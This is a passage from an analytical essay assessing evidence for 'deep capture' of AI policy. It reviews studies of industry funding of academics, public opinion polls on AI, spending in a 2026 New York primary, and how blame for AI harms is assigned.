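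A more basic difficulty is that the list of capture mechanisms includes lobbying and bribery but also breaking existing laws, complaining about unfair rules and promoting AI without evidence. A company can do any of these without changing an official's mind. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues do not require capture to result in a policy that harms the public, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, but a count of reported tactics can't establish this.

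The item on the list closest to deep capture is "Government adopting industry framing", which appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness in eight articles. But governments worried about competitiveness long before the AI industry existed, and news reports rarely show where a minister got an idea.

Birhane and colleagues also cite research finding that technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s reporting on AI, and civil society 6%. Journalists tended to describe industry insiders as experts and civil society representatives as sceptics. If that is typical, the industry's spokespeople start with more credibility than its critics. Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies influence the media too, although they pointed out that plenty of outlets are "super anti-tech".

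### Which story serves the industry

Birhane and colleagues found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the 100 articles they studied, more often than any other argument they coded as a justification for capture. Complaints about red tape came next, followed by appeals to national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in the AI race. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

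Yet according to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" for the opposite danger. They have in mind Stigler's model, in which established companies welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because these keep out new competitors. Metcalf (2025) likewise warns that safety rules can protect incumbents. On this view, talk of danger serves the leading developers. Some who make this accusation have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, has made it, and in 2023 the firm announced that it would donate to political candidates who shared its views on technology. Wei and colleagues question how sincere such accusations are when they suit the companies that make them.

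Their interviews gave the incumbent theory little support. Only three of the 17 mentioned competition. One expert said developers were not yet seeking protection through regulation because they had yet to commercialise AI successfully, but that reason is weaker now that the leading developers have found plenty of customers. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested a motive that would apply at any time: a large company might want its existing practices written into law, so that it could avoid new spending while its competitors had to catch up.

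Yew and Judge (2025) suggest that companies may also use safety arguments against oversight. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts had a similar fear about AI companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and their voluntary commitments to the White House. These experts thought such promises could set the agenda for regulation or make it look less necessary. So a company may talk about safety to get strict rules or to avoid them, and it may also be worried about safety.

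Hanson and Yosifon's theory helps somewhat here because it depends on interests that companies share. A licence for large models would benefit a few developers at the expense of their rivals, who would have reason to object. Almost any AI company gains if officials believe that regulation stifles innovation, so that belief is a better candidate for deep capture, at least on the broad reading. National interest is a less dependable argument for the industry because it can also justify restrictions. Dally asked senators to balance national security against preserving the American lead.

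But as with law and economics, an idea may be true no matter who benefits from it. Shapiro quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, who wrote that a powerful group's support for an idea "does not necessarily imply that it is wrong". The same applies to the industry's critics. Foundations including MacArthur and Luminate fund Birhane's laboratory, but that funding does not make its analysis less likely to be correct.

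Whether regulation stifles innovation depends on the rule, and coding hearings or news articles can't settle the question. The value of innovation also matters, and some of Wei and colleagues' experts listed innovation among the public interests that AI regulation should serve. An official who gives innovation a lot of weight may have absorbed the industry's view, or may have reached the same conclusion as those experts.

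## Evidence on AI researchers and public opinion

### Company money in computer science

In most of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts said that AI companies influence policy through academics. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, had already tried to measure how many academics had financial ties to technology companies. They looked up 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

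Abdalla and Abdalla could determine whether professors had received company money for only 149 of them, and 77 of those (52%) had. Among professors who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company money. Also counting company-funded graduate study and past employment, including internships, raised this share to 97%.

The 97% may be too high, because professors without connections were more likely to be classed as unknown. One known internship was enough to count a professor as connected, but ruling out any connection required a fairly complete record of the person's funding and jobs. If all 16 ethics authors with unknown histories had no connection, the share would still be 65%.

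The figures also don't show that companies singled out ethicists. Professors working on AI of any kind were just as likely to have company grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the companies' general interest in AI may explain much of the pattern. They counted awards of any size, no matter how long ago the professor won them.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for a lot of academic research after the first reports linking smoking to cancer. The lawyers who controlled much of that money refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The public learned this only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. Nobody has obtained similar files from the technology industry, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that its companies set out to influence academia. They also admit they chose the comparison partly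 for the "negative gut reaction" that tobacco provokes, which is a reason to judge their figures separately from the analogy.

A few signs suggest that Google intends to influence opinion through research. Leaked documents show the company telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded the paper. Hanson and Yosifon would expect a company to use credible messengers this way. Google has also argued that funding matters, questioning a watchdog's reports about the company because Oracle, a rival, had paid for the watchdog's work.

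A professor who takes no company money may still need a company's data or computers. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few corporations control, and owed little to new scientific techniques. In her view, this gives the corporations influence over the field and puts critical researchers in a "treacherous position". *Capital and CHI* (2025) develops a similar theory about research on how people use computers. Neither work measures the effects of this dependence. Researchers who can't get access to a large model can't study it, but their opinion of the company that owns it may not change.

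Rodrigo Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), comes closer to a claim about belief. Ochigame had worked at the lab, whose director, Joichi Ito, led academic projects on AI ethics until he resigned over his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame argued in The Intercept that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame wrote that most of the well-funded work favoured voluntary or moderate adjustments to controversial technologies over legal limits, but conceded that some of the research was "useful and nuanced".

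As an insider, Ochigame could see things that a survey of CVs would miss. But the match Ochigame describes between what researchers wrote and what companies wanted does not prove that the companies influenced the researchers, who may have favoured moderate measures because they thought them wiser.

### Whether the money changes conclusions

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies could skew a body of research without anyone committing fraud. Most of its examples concern social media, where companies have studied their users for longer than AI companies have.

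The simplest method is to publish good news and keep bad news private. Meta's researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people grieve and live longer. Four of its staff alleged, in documents they gave to Congress, that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said that any deletions were to protect minors' privacy. Researchers can also choose designs that make a harm hard to find. In many experiments, participants leave a platform for a few weeks, but if social media makes people more extreme over several years, a short break may not reverse the effect.

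The choice of statistical threshold also affects which results count as significant. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. When Meta and academic researchers studied the 2020 election, they adjusted their results more strictly for the number of tests. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the adjustment and the equivalent figure was 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have met the threshold Meta used for benefits. Still, adjusting for many tests is good practice, and the looser standard in the first study may be the problem.

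Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the mechanism most relevant to deep capture industrial selection. A company can choose to fund only researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it, without trying to influence their work. Those researchers then publish more, win promotion, and become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work. Drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats by supporting scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Hanson and Yosifon made much the same point about law professors in their comparison of chickens and eagles, but industrial selection explains more exactly how an idea could spread among sincere people without anyone changing their mind.

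The effect of funding on researchers is hard to measure. Studies paid for by drug companies report better results for those companies' products, and scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The money may have changed the researchers' conclusions, or the companies may have picked researchers who would have reached those conclusions anyway. Both could do the same harm to public knowledge, but only the first would mean that funding had captured the researchers' own beliefs.

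The evidence on AI is weaker still. Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties but did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how bias could arise and give examples, but they do not estimate how common it is. A stronger study would follow AI researchers before and after their first company grant, as Ash and colleagues followed judges before and after an economics course, and compare them with researchers whose applications failed.

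Poor disclosure would make such a study harder. Meta's research website names more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. The gap is only a rough sign of poor disclosure because it compares people with publications. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who reported industry funding and declared no competing interests, and suspect that most of these authors don't think the funding affects their work. Hanson and Yosifon would expect authors to believe this, but authors whose work really was unaffected would believe it too.

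Companies also pressure researchers openly. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. Like Galileo, Gebru faced an institution that could punish her for what she published but had not persuaded her.

Even these critics see value in working with industry. Companies hold data that academics can't get elsewhere, and collaboration can carry academic ideas into products that millions of people use. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that companies have paid for much good research, and that academics often can't get access to these systems without a conflict of interest. They still favour ending or severely limiting financial ties between companies and academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute separation and ask for stricter disclosure, independent ethical review and legal access to company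 data. Legal access looks especially useful, because researchers would get some of the benefits of collaboration without needing the company's goodwill.

### A public that distrusts AI

If deep capture includes any widespread belief that an industry's power has secured, as on the broad reading, a captured public should think well of AI, or at least want its development to continue at full speed. In polls, most Americans say instead that it is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives similar figures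 for February, with 63% saying too fast and 2% too slowly.

Poll answers depend on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five used randomly recruited samples, and in each, more people were negative than positive. The split was 52% to 9% in Pew's survey and 55% to 34% in one from Quinnipiac University. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

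The trend doesn't support the thesis either. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. Chatbots became common over roughly the same period, and about a quarter of adults now use one every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. In Gallup's polling, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years before they worsened. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly.

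The public also does not seem to have adopted the arguments that companies most often make to officials. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

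Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Anyone who thinks that talk of danger helps the leading developers could reply that the public has absorbed the industry's message after all. That might explain some of the fear about human survival, but it explains other complaints less well. One truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports opposition to data centers, which every large developer needs.

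Still, people who dislike an industry can hold beliefs that help it, such as the belief that nobody can stop AI, which Leach found among senators. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes the public as anxious about AI while seeing its expansion as "all but inevitable". Anyone who believes this has less reason to campaign for limits. But the belief doesn't seem to have made people stop caring about the pace of development, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it.

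Distrust of government may help the industry more. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. Shapiro thought that business had spent decades encouraging such doubts, but they could also have many other sources, including what people have seen the government do. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI.

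An industry can also get its way without public support. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, although 67% of adults disapprove of how he is handling the issue. If AI companies have disproportionate influence over policy, the polls suggest that they exert it through officials rather than by winning over the public, which would be closer to shallow capture.

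### Two sides in a New York primary

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence voters directly, but they did not all want the same result. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a law regulating AI, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent $7.6 million against him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups partly funded by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, spent more than $10 million supporting him. An Anthropic investor pledged another $3.5 million.

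Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, according to media projections reported in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat* (Strauss, 2026). Leading the Future got the result it wanted, despite spending less than the other side. We can't tell from one election whether its advertisements were the reason.

The contest is a problem for the part of Hanson and Yosifon's argument that treats corporations as having a common aim. Competing companies may all gain from a public belief in free choice, but here they paid to promote opposing views of regulation. The advertising may still have affected people who saw none of it. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI. If so, it would have changed their conduct through fear, without necessarily changing their beliefs.

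### Who gets the blame

The strict reading, which concerns only dispositionism, predicts that when AI causes harm, people will blame the user and pay little attention to how the company designed the AI.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues show that several industries have tried to shift blame onto individuals. Carmakers pointed to the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians, and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. Facebook argued in a study that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories.

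Nudges fit dispositionism only partly. They work by changing what is on the screen at the moment of choice, so they depend on the situation affecting what people do. But they still leave it to the user to behave better, and the company's recommendation system stays the same.

A less deliberate influence may matter more. For years, platforms gave outside researchers data about what users posted and shared, but very little about what the algorithms showed them. Researchers therefore studied the users, without anyone having to persuade them that users were to blame. This closely resembles the fundamental attribution error, except that researchers focused on the person because they lacked data about the situation, not out of a habit of mind.

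That evidence concerns what scientists studied, mostly on social media, and is of little use for judging whom the public holds responsible for harm from AI. The opinion polls don't settle that question either. Americans' low trust in businesses that use AI gives little reason to think they regard companies as blameless. But someone can distrust AI companies in general and still think that a man who follows a chatbot's bad advice has himself to blame.

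A developer sued over harm to a user has an obvious reason to say that the user misused the product, whether or not a judge or jury believes it, so its arguments in court are no substitute for asking people what they think. To test the strict reading, pollsters could describe the same harm to several groups of people, vary what they say about the product's design and the user's choices, and ask who should pay. If people still blamed the user after learning that the design had made the harm likely, that would be evidence of dispositionism. To connect it with the industry, researchers would also have to show that hearing the companies' arguments made people more likely to blame the user in this way.
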